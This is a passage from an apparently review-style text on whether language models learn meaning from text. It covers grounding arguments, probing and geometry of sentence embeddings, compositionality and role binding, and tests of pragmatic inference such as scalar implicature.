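The colour result does not establish reference, the link between a word and the thing it names. A model could have the distances between colours right with nothing to connect *red* to the appearance of red, just as a map that shows only the distances between towns gives their arrangement but not which way is north. In another 2021 study, Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few examples that linked words to the world. The models could then align their own structure with the real one, which suggests that they had learned most of the relations from text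 and that the examples mainly showed how to match those relations to the world.

This counts against the third premise. If a learner needs only a few examples from the other side of a relation, it must have already learned a lot about that relation from text. But Bender and Koller can reply that the octopus has no examples at all.

### What text can reveal in principle

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the third premise in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They used another of Bender and Koller's examples, a system that tries to learn what programs do from source code alone. Programmers often write checks such as `assert x == 3`, which state that two expressions have the same value and so provide indirect evidence about meaning. Merrill and colleagues asked whether a learner that can ask if any number of such checks hold could work out which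 expressions are equivalent.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic, a learner can correctly identify all equivalent expressions. It puts all possible strings in a fixed order and, for each expression, goes through the list until it reaches the first string with an equal value. *2+6* and *4+4* both lead to the same string, so the learner classes them as equivalent without ever learning what 8 is.

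If values depend on context, the answer can be no. Suppose programs compare a number *n* with a secret number *M*, which may be infinite, and the learner has to decide whether the expression *n < M* is always equivalent to *True*. The learner tries 5, 80 and 1,000, and the expression is true each time. But *M* could be infinite or 1,001, and these give different results for every *n* from 1,001 up. However many numbers the learner tries, some finite *M* larger than all of them also fits the answers.

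This proves that text with checks is not always enough, but the proof requires perfect answers for numbers of any size. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* were limited, the learner could find *M* quickly by repeatedly halving the range. They make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) gives a more hopeful result. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. After *I have two cats*, people are unlikely to add *I don't have a cat*, which contradicts it, or *I have a cat*, which tells the listener nothing new. They might well add *One is orange*. The probability that one sentence follows another therefore carries information about what the sentences mean. For two sentences *x* and *y*, the test is

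$$\hat E(x,y)=\log\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}-\log\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the text stops. The first term compares continuing *x* with *y* to stopping after *x*. The second does the same for repeating *y*. If *x* entails *y*, saying *y* after *x* should be as pointless as saying *y* twice, so the score should be close to zero. This holds for an ideal model of speakers who always avoid redundancy.

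Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment better than chance on standard collections of sentence pairs, and it usually worked better on models that predicted text better. But entailed sentences had higher scores than others, whereas the theory predicted lower ones. The predicted direction worked better only for some constructions, such as sentences with *and* and *or*.

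The researchers blame the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. In books, news, reviews and other text, they found that between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them, far more than such speakers would produce. People restate things, for instance when they explain them. The experiment shows that the probabilities carry information about entailment, but not that the models represent entailment as such. An entailed sentence often shares words with the one before it, which could also make it more probable.

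These results concern what sentences mean by convention. Bender and Koller's definition is about what speakers intend, and Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculated how much of that anyone can recover from an utterance alone. Let *M* be the intended meaning, *U* the utterance and *C* the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance has two parts:

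$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

The uncertainty about a word's meaning that remains when only the utterance is known has two parts, ambiguity that would remain even with the context and ambiguity that the context would resolve. Any vector computed from the utterance alone leaves at least this much uncertainty, which limits how often a probe can recover the meaning, however much text the model was trained on.

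Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so *Have chewing gum?* can mean *Do you have chewing gum?* Cheng and Cotterell tried to predict the intended pronoun from models' hidden states for about 900,000 lines of television subtitles. A simple rule that picks the pronoun if the speaker says it and otherwise guesses *I* was right 85% of the time. The theoretical limit was about 93%. Predictions from the six models' hidden states were not much better than the rule, even for models also trained on images.

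A single utterance doesn't contain everything its speaker meant, so the limit applies equally to a person who reads one line without seeing the programme. It doesn't show that text-only models are worse at meaning than people. A model that reads the earlier dialogue has part of the context, so its limit would be higher.

### What interpretability evidence can settle

Bender and Koller's argument is a priori, so it doesn't depend on facts about vectors. Piantadosi and Hill take the opposite position, that we can find out what meanings a model has only by examining how its internal states relate to each other. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Pavlick has also argued that the question is empirical and that researchers should settle it by studying representations.

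Part of the question of what word vectors capture is empirical. Researchers can measure whether a model's representations of colours are arranged like people's, how many labelled examples the model needs to connect them to real colours, and whether its hidden state for *rock* changes with the word's sense. They can also replace the musical sense of *rock* with the geological one inside the model and check whether it then writes about cliffs. These experiments test whether the relations that Piantadosi and Hill care about are present in the model and whether the model uses them.

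If a text-only model passed all of these tests, it would have much of what makes words meaningful to people, on Piantadosi and Hill's account. On Bender and Koller's account, it would still lack meaning unless it had learned what speakers intend by their words. If the two sides accepted the same measurements, their only disagreement could be about what to call "meaning".

These methods also cannot detect inherited reference, but for a different reason. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's word *Peano* refers to Peano because of where its training text came from. A network that got exactly the same weights by chance would have no such history behind its word. No probe or intervention could tell the two networks apart, because their hidden states and answers would be identical.

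## How sentence vectors combine word information

*Dog bites man* and *man bites dog* contain the same words, so averaging static word vectors gives both sentences the same vector. For example, if the vectors for *dog*, *man* and *bites* were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average for both sentences would be (0.33, 0.33, 0.33).

Some language models, such as BERT, add information about position to each word's vector before the first layer, while others, such as Llama, use position only when computing attention. Adding position vectors doesn't by itself let a sum of word vectors distinguish two sentences that contain the same words in a different order, because the position vectors add up to the same total in both. Adding the same "subject" marker to whichever noun is the subject would also fail, because each sentence has one subject and both sums would change by the same amount.

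Two sentences with the same words in a different order can have different average hidden states because attention mixes the words unequally. Suppose *dog*, *man* and *bites* start as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and attention adds half of the subject's vector to the verb's. *Bites* becomes (0.5, 0, 1) in *dog bites man* and (0, 0.5, 1) in *man bites dog*. The sentence averages are then (0.5, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.5, 0.33), which still have a cosine similarity of 0.94.

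### Ways to build a sentence vector

Averaging the token vectors is more common than using the vector for BERT's special [CLS] token. In a next-token model, researchers can also use the last token's hidden state, since it is the only one that can contain information from the whole sentence.

The last token's hidden state depends on the order in which the model processes the words. *ReverseEOL* (2026) describes a method that runs a text through the model forwards and backwards and uses the last hidden state from each run. In the backward run, each word's hidden state can reflect the words that originally came after it, so the backward run's last hidden state adds information that the forward run's lacks.

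Many sentence vectors come from encoders, models with further training on pairs of sentences that have similar meanings. A common version of this training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{b'}e^{\cos(a,b')/\tau}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the vectors of a matching pair, *b′* runs over *b* and the vectors of sentences that don't match *a*, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when *a* moves closer to *b* and further from the rest. Averaging has no weights to adjust, so training has to change the hidden states being averaged. The loss rewards only distinctions that help identify the matching sentence. If all the other sentences are about different topics, an encoder can reach a low loss by representing the topic without representing who did what.

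### What survives averaging

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes on ten tasks in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, an early attempt to find out what sentence vectors contain. Two tasks concerned the surface of a sentence (its length, and which of 1,000 words it contained). Three concerned its structure (whether two neighbouring words had changed places, how deep the syntax tree was, and which phrases made up the sentence). The other five asked for the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject, the number of its object, whether a random noun or verb had replaced the original one, and whether two clauses had changed places.

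Averages of static vectors did no better than chance at detecting swapped words, replaced words or swapped clauses. They did very well on the tense of the main verb and the number of the subject, even though those verbs and subjects were different in training and testing. Conneau and colleagues found that other words in a sentence often carry the same information. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, and in 75.9% of those for subject number, the subject had the same number as most of the other nouns. Because the average reflects the majority, a probe can read the subject's number from it even though nothing in the average links that number to the subject. The average for *The boy fed the cats, dogs and birds* would lean towards the plural, although the subject is singular.

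In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) traced word-level features into the averaged vectors of three encoders, using 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus of American English. A linear probe on the hidden states of MiniLM, a small six-layer encoder, predicted part of speech with 0.89 accuracy before the states were averaged, and a nonlinear probe reached 0.94. Probes could barely recover a word's position in the sentence.

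They then rewrote each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions *dₖ*. A sparse autoencoder does the same, but this version also learned to predict parts of speech and grammatical relations. The average of these sums is the sum of the averages:

$$s=\sum_k \bar z_k\,d_k,\qquad a_k=\bar z_k\,(d_k\cdot s)$$

The average strength of feature $k$ over all the tokens in the sentence is $\bar z_k$, and the feature's contribution to the sentence vector $s$ is $a_k$. A feature contributes a lot if it is strong on average and points in much the same direction as $s$. If the hidden states can be rebuilt exactly from the feature directions, the contributions add up to $s \cdot s$, the squared length of the sentence vector, so $a_k$ is feature $k$'s share of that total.

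Averaging loses information about how a feature's strength varies across tokens. A feature with strengths 4, 0, 0 and 0 on four tokens has the same average as one with a strength of 1 on each.

In MiniLM, features of nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the sentence vectors, and punctuation features contributed far less. Among grammatical relations, the main word of the sentence, subjects and objects contributed most. A feature for numerals such as *400* contributed little. These rankings partly reflect how common each kind of word is. They also measure only the size of a feature, not whether a probe could still recover it from the average. Tehenan and colleagues trained probes only on the hidden states of single words.

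The learned directions also captured grammatical relations between words much less well than parts of speech. The best set for MiniLM had an F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that penalizes both missed and false labels) of 0.87 on part of speech, but no set scored above 0.44 on grammatical relations. Even if a "subject" feature can still be detected after averaging, the average doesn't show which noun it came from.

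### Separating syntax from meaning

Researchers can also average vectors across sentences. If many sentences share a structure but differ in meaning, their average vector should keep the structure and lose most of the meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) used this idea to study DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

They started with 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, generated by other language models. Each sentence followed one of 96 templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. *We must carefully observe the rules*, for example, consists of a pronoun, a modal verb, an adverb, a verb, a determiner and a plural noun. They matched each sentence with three kinds of partner:

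- a syntactic twin with the same template and an unrelated meaning, such as *We can barely see the stars*
- an English paraphrase with a different structure, such as *The rules must be followed with care*
- translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish

The syntactic centroid *Sᵢ* of sentence *i* is the average vector of all *n* twins that share its template. The semantic centroid *Tᵢ* is the average over its six translations:

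$$S_i=\frac1n\sum_{\alpha=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha},\qquad T_i=\frac16\sum_{\gamma=1}^{6}t_i^{\gamma}$$

To remove syntax from the sentence's own vector *Xᵢ*, they subtracted everything that lies along the syntactic centroid:

$$X_i\;\rightarrow\;X_i-\frac{X_i\cdot S_i}{|S_i|^2}\,S_i$$

If *Xᵢ* is (3, 4) and *Sᵢ* is (2, 0), this subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The part removed accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length of *Xᵢ*. Removing meaning works the same way, with *Tᵢ* in place of *Sᵢ*.

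Acevedo and colleagues measured the similarity between two sets of sentence vectors by comparing nearest neighbours. If the nearest neighbour of sentence 12 is sentence 40, the paraphrase of sentence 40 should also be close to the paraphrase of sentence 12. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the two sets of vectors are unrelated.

The results depended on the layer and on how the researchers built the sentence vectors. When they joined the hidden states of the last few tokens end to end, the syntactic similarity of twins exceeded 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the tokens discards word order, so it lowered this similarity, though it stayed above 0.4. The similarity of paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and lower again in the last layer. Averaging raised it, since paraphrases express the same meaning in a different order.

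Removing a sentence's own syntactic or semantic centroid considerably reduced the corresponding kind of similarity, usually by more than removing another sentence's centroid did. Some syntax and some meaning are therefore linearly encoded. Removing the semantic centroid hardly affected syntactic similarity, but removing the syntactic centroid clearly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

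They then tested whether a linear probe could identify each sentence's template, and whether a cosine similarity search ranked the correct paraphrase among the three closest matches. The table gives the best result from any layer.

| What they removed | Template named correctly | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| the sentence's meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| the sentence's syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |
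| another sentence's meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| another template's syntax | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Here, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find, and the same happened in Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B. The asymmetry between syntax and meaning therefore depends on the measure. A paraphrase has a different structure from the original, so removing structure may remove one of the differences between them.

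The drop from 0.85 to 0.10 is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers trained the probe on intact vectors and did not retrain it after the removal, whereas Lasri and colleagues trained a new probe after each deletion. The removal also relies on knowing each sentence's template, so a new probe could identify the template from the missing direction. The search still found 66% of the paraphrases after the researchers removed the semantic centroids, so these centroids capture only part of the vectors' information about meaning. In the middle layers, both centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors.

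### Parts of speech as a stand-in for syntax

A template, or sequence of parts of speech, doesn't always determine a sentence's structure. Acevedo and colleagues give the example of *I ate the mango with a spoon*, where the last phrase belongs with the verb. *I liked the twist in the plot* has the same template, but its last phrase belongs with *the twist*. The researchers checked examples from every template and found that, in practice, most templates had a single structure. Their comparison requires only that different templates have different structures, which they do.

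A bigger problem for the interpretation is that the templates contain more than syntax. Their labels distinguish singular from plural nouns and past from present verbs, and these differences are part of a sentence's meaning. Sentences with the same template also have the same number of words. Removing a syntactic centroid may therefore remove tense, number and length as well as structure, which could be another reason it affects the similarity of paraphrases. Testing sentences that share a template but differ in structure, like the two above, would show how much of the centroid reflects structure.

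### Who did what to whom

The search for paraphrases doesn't test whether a vector distinguishes *dog bites man* from *man bites dog*. The 2,000 or so sentences are about different things, so a vector that represented only the topic would find most of the paraphrases. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, designed a harder test. They wrote 94 sentences such as *The lawyer saved the author*, in which either person could plausibly have done the saving, and made four versions of each:

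| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Reversed roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

*The lawyer saved the author* has the same roles as *The author was saved by the lawyer* and the same structure as *The author saved the lawyer*. If roles mattered most, its vector would be closer to that of the passive sentence. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon (8 billion parameters), the similarity between sentence vectors followed structure rather than roles, unlike human participants' judgements. The main analysis took the sentence vector from BERT's special marker and from the final full stop in the other models. Averaging the token vectors gave much the same result.

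The comparison is a hard test because the role-reversed sentence keeps every word of the original, while the passive adds *was* and *by*. These differences in wording could obscure a smaller difference in roles, as in the example with a cosine of 0.94. But Denning and colleagues also looked for roles in subsets of the hidden units and found little evidence there.

Some attention heads reliably distinguished who did what to whom, regardless of sentence structure. The models can therefore extract this information, but it has little influence on the sentence vector.

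### Predicting the whole from its parts

A representation is compositional if the vector for a whole is predictable from its parts. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version, in which the vectors for the parts add up to the vector for the whole. The study used 2,458 requests, each labeled with the concepts it mentions. For example, a request for an adventure film at a cinema in Newark has the labels *genre*, *theater name* and *location*. The requests covered 47 concepts in 90 combinations, and the researchers averaged the vectors of all the requests with the same combination.

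They held out one combination at a time and used the others to estimate a vector for each concept. They then added the vectors for the concepts in the held-out combination to predict its average, and compared the prediction with the true average. As a control, they shuffled the labels.

| Model | Cosine with the true vector | Cosine, shuffled labels | True vector among the five nearest | Among the five nearest, shuffled labels |
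|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Sums of concept vectors predict the vectors of new combinations far better than chance, but much of this accuracy may come from the words alone. In BERT, the true vector was among the five nearest to the sum for 44% of combinations before training and for 48% after two million steps.

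Guo and colleagues also report that compositionality drops in MiniLM's last layer, where the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the cosine for shuffled labels falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the last layer separates real labels from shuffled ones more clearly than the layer before it.

In *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) treated sentences as sets of information. For example, the overlap of *Emma enjoyed her walk in the park and took many photographs* and *Emma walked in the park and admired the blooming flowers* is *Emma walked in the park*. The difference is what only the first sentence says, and the union is everything that either says. They tested 16 models on about 192,000 examples, built from news articles by having GPT-3.5 merge neighbouring sentences.

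In one test, Bansal and colleagues subtracted the second sentence's vector from the first's and checked whether the result was closer to the difference sentence than to the second sentence. MiniLM passed 76% of the time, and nine large language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, passed 49% to 62% of the time. The researchers suggest that encoders such as MiniLM do better because they are trained only to produce useful sentence vectors. The scoring may also contribute. A model passed only if the difference between the two similarities exceeded a margin, and the researchers averaged the results over several margins. This penalises any model whose cosine similarities all lie close together, as Llama-2's seem to in the previous table.

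Another of their results shows the limits of the analogy with sets. They compared the vector of each combined sentence with the plane that contains the vectors of the two original sentences. Both the overlap and the union usually fell between the originals, so the direction within that plane doesn't distinguish what two sentences share from everything they say together. Averages would behave the same way, since mixing the words of two sentences produces a vector between the original two.

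None of these tests depends on the roles words play in a sentence. Adding *genre* and *location* gives the same sum in either order, so a model could score perfectly on them and still give *dog bites man* and *man bites dog* the same vector.

### What cosine similarity misses

Most of this research relies on cosine similarity, which depends on all the coordinates of a vector. If only the third coordinate carries the information of interest, cosine similarity can be misleading. The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have the same third coordinate, but their cosine similarity is 0.01. It is 0.98 for (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), whose third coordinates have opposite signs.

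Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found both situations in real models. They built three vectors for each sentence, using the average of its tokens, the special marker and a random token. In Electra and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, the average and the marker were almost at right angles. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together. They then trained linear probes on 216 tasks covering grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. These are the scores for one of the tasks, which concerns agreement between words like *themselves* and the nouns they refer to:

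| Model | Average | Marker | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.782 | 0.727 | 0.586 |
| RoBERTa | 0.825 | 0.345 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa | 0.954 | 0.835 | 0.717 |
| Electra | 0.977 | 0.937 | 0.712 |

Electra's nearly perpendicular vectors did about equally well, while RoBERTa's similar ones gave very different results.

Two kinds of vector could score equally well while storing different clues. To check whether they do, Nastase and Merlo trained a small network to recognise the sequence of phrases in a sentence, including whether each phrase was singular or plural. In BERT and Electra, a network trained on averages also worked on the marker's vectors, so both kinds of vector encode this information in the same way. In DeBERTa, the network failed on both kinds. The sentences followed only 14 patterns, and earlier work by the same group suggests that the vectors contain clues such as phrase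 boundaries and grammatical number rather than the pattern as a whole.

Part of the mismatch may arise because every marker vector contains the same large component, which would put it far from every average regardless of the sentence's meaning. Subtracting each group's mean would remove this component. The result is a reason for caution when comparing different kinds of vector, but it applies less directly to comparing two sentence vectors made by the same method.

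Researchers can test sentence vectors with puzzles instead of cosine similarity. In *Blackbird Language Matrices*, Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present seven sentences that follow a pattern, such as *The computer with the program is broken* and *The computers with the program are broken*, and ask which of several sentences comes next. Some wrong answers break the pattern and others break a rule of grammar, so a system's mistakes show what it failed to represent. Simple networks that received only sentence vectors solved many of these puzzles, which suggests that the vectors contain usable information about phrases and whether they are singular or plural.

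### Roles, negation and quantifiers

A single word such as *not* may change a sentence vector only a little, even when it reverses the meaning. In an average over *n* tokens, the vector for *not* has a weight of 1/*n*, apart from any effect the word has on the other tokens' hidden states. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with copies altered in other ways. With fastText vectors, the negated sentences were closer to the originals than the altered copies were. Some encoders placed the altered copies closer, but the method separated the two groups less well as sentences got longer.

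A single vector can hold such distinctions if it is trained to. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder whose vector has separate parts for roles, negation, quantity and other aspects of meaning. Its developers trained each part to match a similarity score computed from graphs of the sentences' meanings. *Two men are singing* and *Three men are singing* have an overall similarity of 0.76, and the parts show that the shared concepts raise this score while the different quantities lower it. Because this structure comes from the graphs, it doesn't explain what ordinary training produces.

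Quantifier scope is harder because a vector has to represent which quantifier depends on the other, as well as which quantifiers are present. For example, *Every boy sang a song* can mean that they all sang the same song or that each sang a different one. None of the studies above tests scope. *Sentence Smith* (2025) is a program that creates test sentences by editing a graph of the original sentence's meaning. Its edits include swapped roles and negation, but not changes in scope.

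Researchers also have not explained how a sentence vector binds a noun to its role. The best evidence on binding concerns separate tokens. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as *Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.* and measured how the last hidden state changed when the question was about Bob instead of Alice, averaging this change over many lists. Adding the average change to the hidden state for a question about the first fact in a new list of four made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the second. Across all such switches between the four facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer 84.1% of the time, compared with 53.9% for Gemma 3 4B and 36.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding random directions instead almost never worked.

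When Zhou replaced the whole hidden state with one from a different list, Qwen usually answered with the fact at the same place in its own list, and rarely with the answer from the other list. The hidden state therefore indicates which fact to read, while the content of the facts stays in the hidden states of earlier tokens.

This suggests why next-word prediction might not produce a complete sentence vector. The model can attend to earlier tokens whenever it needs them, so the last token only has to contain what helps predict the next word. Much the same words can follow *The lawyer saved the author.* and *The author saved the lawyer.*, so the theory of Zhao, Behnia and colleagues would predict similar final hidden states for the two sentences. This fits what Denning and colleagues found at the full stop, but the theory covers only the last layer and makes no prediction about averages.

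For encoders, an explanation would have to start from the training pairs. Pairs that differ only in roles, negation or scope would force the encoder to reflect those differences in its vectors, while ordinary pairs might not. No theory yet predicts which of these distinctions an encoder will keep after training on a given set of pairs.

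## Pragmatic information: implied meaning, speech acts and discourse

*Can you open the window?* has the same words and the same roles whether the speaker is asking about someone's injured arm or wants some fresh air. The difference lies in what the speaker means by asking, which is the subject of pragmatics. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey the field's categories, including these four:

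- An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. If a customer asks *Do you sell paste?* and the shopkeeper answers *I sell rubber cement*, the answer is literally about rubber cement, but the customer learns that the shop has no paste.
- A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. Someone who says *The Queen of England is bald* literally makes a claim about her hair, but also treats it as settled that England has a queen.
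- A speech act is what a speaker does by saying something, such as asking, promising or warning. *Can you open the window?* is literally a question about ability and usually a request.
- A discourse relation connects clauses or sentences. *Bob is hungry. He is going to the canteen.* literally gives two facts, but the writer means that the first explains the second.

### Traces of intent in text

A model could learn these unstated meanings from how other people in the text react. In a novel, *Can you open the window?* is more likely to be followed by someone opening a window than by a remark about whether they are able to. *Please open the window* is followed by much the same events, so the theory of next-word prediction implies that the two requests should have similar final hidden states.

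Text also contains more direct traces. Connectives such as *so* and *but* mark discourse relations, and writers sometimes spell out an implicature, as in *some, but not all*. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) reports Reto Gubelmann's more general version of the argument, that a community's norms of language use leave traces in training data and that models can in principle learn those norms.

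Most of this argument is plausible reasoning, but Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested one part of it in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*. They studied scalar implicature, in which people infer from a weaker word that a stronger one does not apply, as when they take *some* to imply *not all*. The strength of the inference varies widely between word pairs. In one earlier experiment, everyone inferred *not always* from *sometimes*, but only 4% inferred *not hideous* from *ugly*.

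Hu and colleagues proposed that the inference is stronger when listeners expect the stronger word as an alternative. To estimate these expectations, they used language models to predict the missing word in sentences such as *The elephant is big, but not …*. A listener might also conclude that the elephant isn't *enormous* because they expected the speaker to say *huge*, which means nearly the same. A second measure therefore averages the probabilities of many alternatives *a*, giving more weight to those whose GloVe vectors are similar to that of the stronger word *s*:

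$$\bar P(s)=\frac{\sum_a P(a)\,\cos(v_s,v_a)}{\sum_a \cos(v_s,v_a)}$$

In an invented example, *enormous* has a probability of 0.02, *huge* has a probability of 0.3, and the cosine between their vectors is 0.8. With only these two alternatives, the weighted average for *enormous* is (0.02 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8)/1.8, or about 0.14, which is about seven times its own probability.

Language models' expectations helped predict how strongly people took *some* to imply *not all* in 1,363 sentences from telephone conversations. Across 148 pairs of words, only the averaged measure was a robust predictor. The probabilities that models learn from text therefore carry information about which implicatures people draw, but the experiment didn't test whether the models draw the same ones.

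### Fixed wording and particular situations

A model could learn some implied meanings from wording alone. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, point out that *Can you pass the salt?* is a request both indoors and outdoors, so a model only needs to learn that *can you* followed by an action tends to precede compliance. The implied meaning of *Have you done your homework?* depends on the situation. A father who says it sternly to a daughter playing a video game means that she should stop and do her homework. A panicked student who says it to classmates is revealing that she hasn't done hers.

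There are many behavioural tests of pragmatics. Ma and colleagues survey tests that include multiple-choice questions about implied meaning, dialogues, and games in which one player has to work out what another is referring to. According to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), some leading models performed nearly as well as humans on selected tests of implicature, while smaller ones often relied on literal readings or shallow cues. Arai and Ren object that many tests focus on phenomena with identifiable cues in the wording.

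Their own test keeps the question fixed and changes the situation. Each item has five possible interpretations, and the wrong ones fit the same question in other situations, so the question's wording can't give away the answer. On 400 difficult items, the best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, chose the interpretation that people agreed on 67% of the time. Individual people did so 88% of the time. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, *Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?* People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose *You clearly can't handle that by yourself.*

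Arai and Ren's selection of items probably exaggerates the gap. They kept only items on which at least four of five people agreed, and chose the difficult ones partly because models had disagreed with people about them. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the result shows that models that handle conventional requests well may still fail when the meaning depends on the situation.

### Instruction tuning

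Most of these tests use chatbots, which are trained further after learning to predict text. Instruction tuning trains them on requests paired with good answers, and preference tuning then favours the kinds of answer that people or other models rank higher. A chatbot that understands a hint may have learned to do so during either kind of tuning, so its success is poor evidence about what models learn from co-occurrence and next-word prediction.

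*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to separate these influences. It tested models on questions such as *Can you come to my party on Friday?* with the reply *I have to work*. A model passed if it gave "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes". *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on newer base models, which have had no instruction or preference tuning.

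| Model | Tested by | Tuned after pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Ruis and colleagues | no | 57.7% |
| OPT-13B | Ruis and colleagues | no | 61.0% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-001 | Ruis and colleagues | yes | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | Ruis and colleagues | yes | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yu and colleagues | no | 63.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Yu and colleagues | no | 71.7% |
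| OLMo-2-32B | Yu and colleagues | no | 75.5% |
| people | Ruis and colleagues | | 86.2% |

Ruis and colleagues concluded that large-scale pretraining had not yet produced pragmatic understanding, though they thought it might at a much larger scale. Newer results weaken this conclusion. Qwen3-0.6B outperformed GPT-3 with less than 1% of its parameters, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the amount and quality of its training text. Next-word prediction can apparently teach models a lot about indirect answers. But the training text of recent base models may contain instructions and chatbot conversations, so these models are not a perfect control.

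Yu and colleagues also asked models to explain replies such as *Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?*, in answer to a question about going to the gym. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of 10. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and models that had gone through both stages of tuning generally scored 8 or more. Some of this gain may come from learning to write better explanations rather than understanding the replies better. Comparing hidden states before and after tuning avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to explain anything.

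### Steering *some* towards *not all*

Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, looked for scalar implicature in the hidden states of Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. The study used 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote sets of three sentences:

- the original: *Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun.*
- the stronger claim: *All pets prefer to sleep in the sun.*
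- the implicature: *Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun.*

Cho took hidden states from several layers, joined them into one vector per sentence, and computed a direction *v* from the stronger claims to the implicatures. The next step was to add a multiple of this direction to the vector *h* of each original sentence:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The outcome was whether *h′* had a higher cosine with the implicature than with the stronger claim. For example, suppose the stronger claim is (1, 0), the implicature is (0, 1) and the original sentence is (3, 1), which is closer to the stronger claim. Adding the direction (−1, 1) twice gives (1, 3), which is closer to the implicature.

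If each sentence had its own direction, as in this example, a large enough α would always produce this result. Cho used the same direction for all 121 pairs, so its success shows that the differences between implicatures and stronger claims have something in common across words. Surface wording could explain this, because typically only the implicatures contain *not*. A direction computed from ordinary negated sentences, such as *The dog is not outside*, would be a useful control.

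Cho sorted the pairs into five grades, from A for strong implicatures to E for weak ones. One condition used the same α for all pairs, and the other used the largest α for grade A and the smallest for grade E. The table shows how much the share of sentences closer to the implicature rose in two of the models.

| Grade | Example | Llama 3, same α | Llama 3, α set by grade | OLMo, same α | OLMo, α set by grade |
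|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *some*, *all* | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | *few*, *none* | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| C | *good*, *excellent* | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| D | *funny*, *hilarious* | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| E | *ugly*, *hideous* | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

The table doesn't support Cho's conclusion that the hidden states encode how strong each implicature is. The effect follows the grades only when Cho sets α by grade. With the same α for every grade, all four models shifted more on grade E than on grade A. One could test the conclusion by assigning the five values of α to the pairs at random. If the effect then followed the random values, the order would come from the intervention rather than the model.

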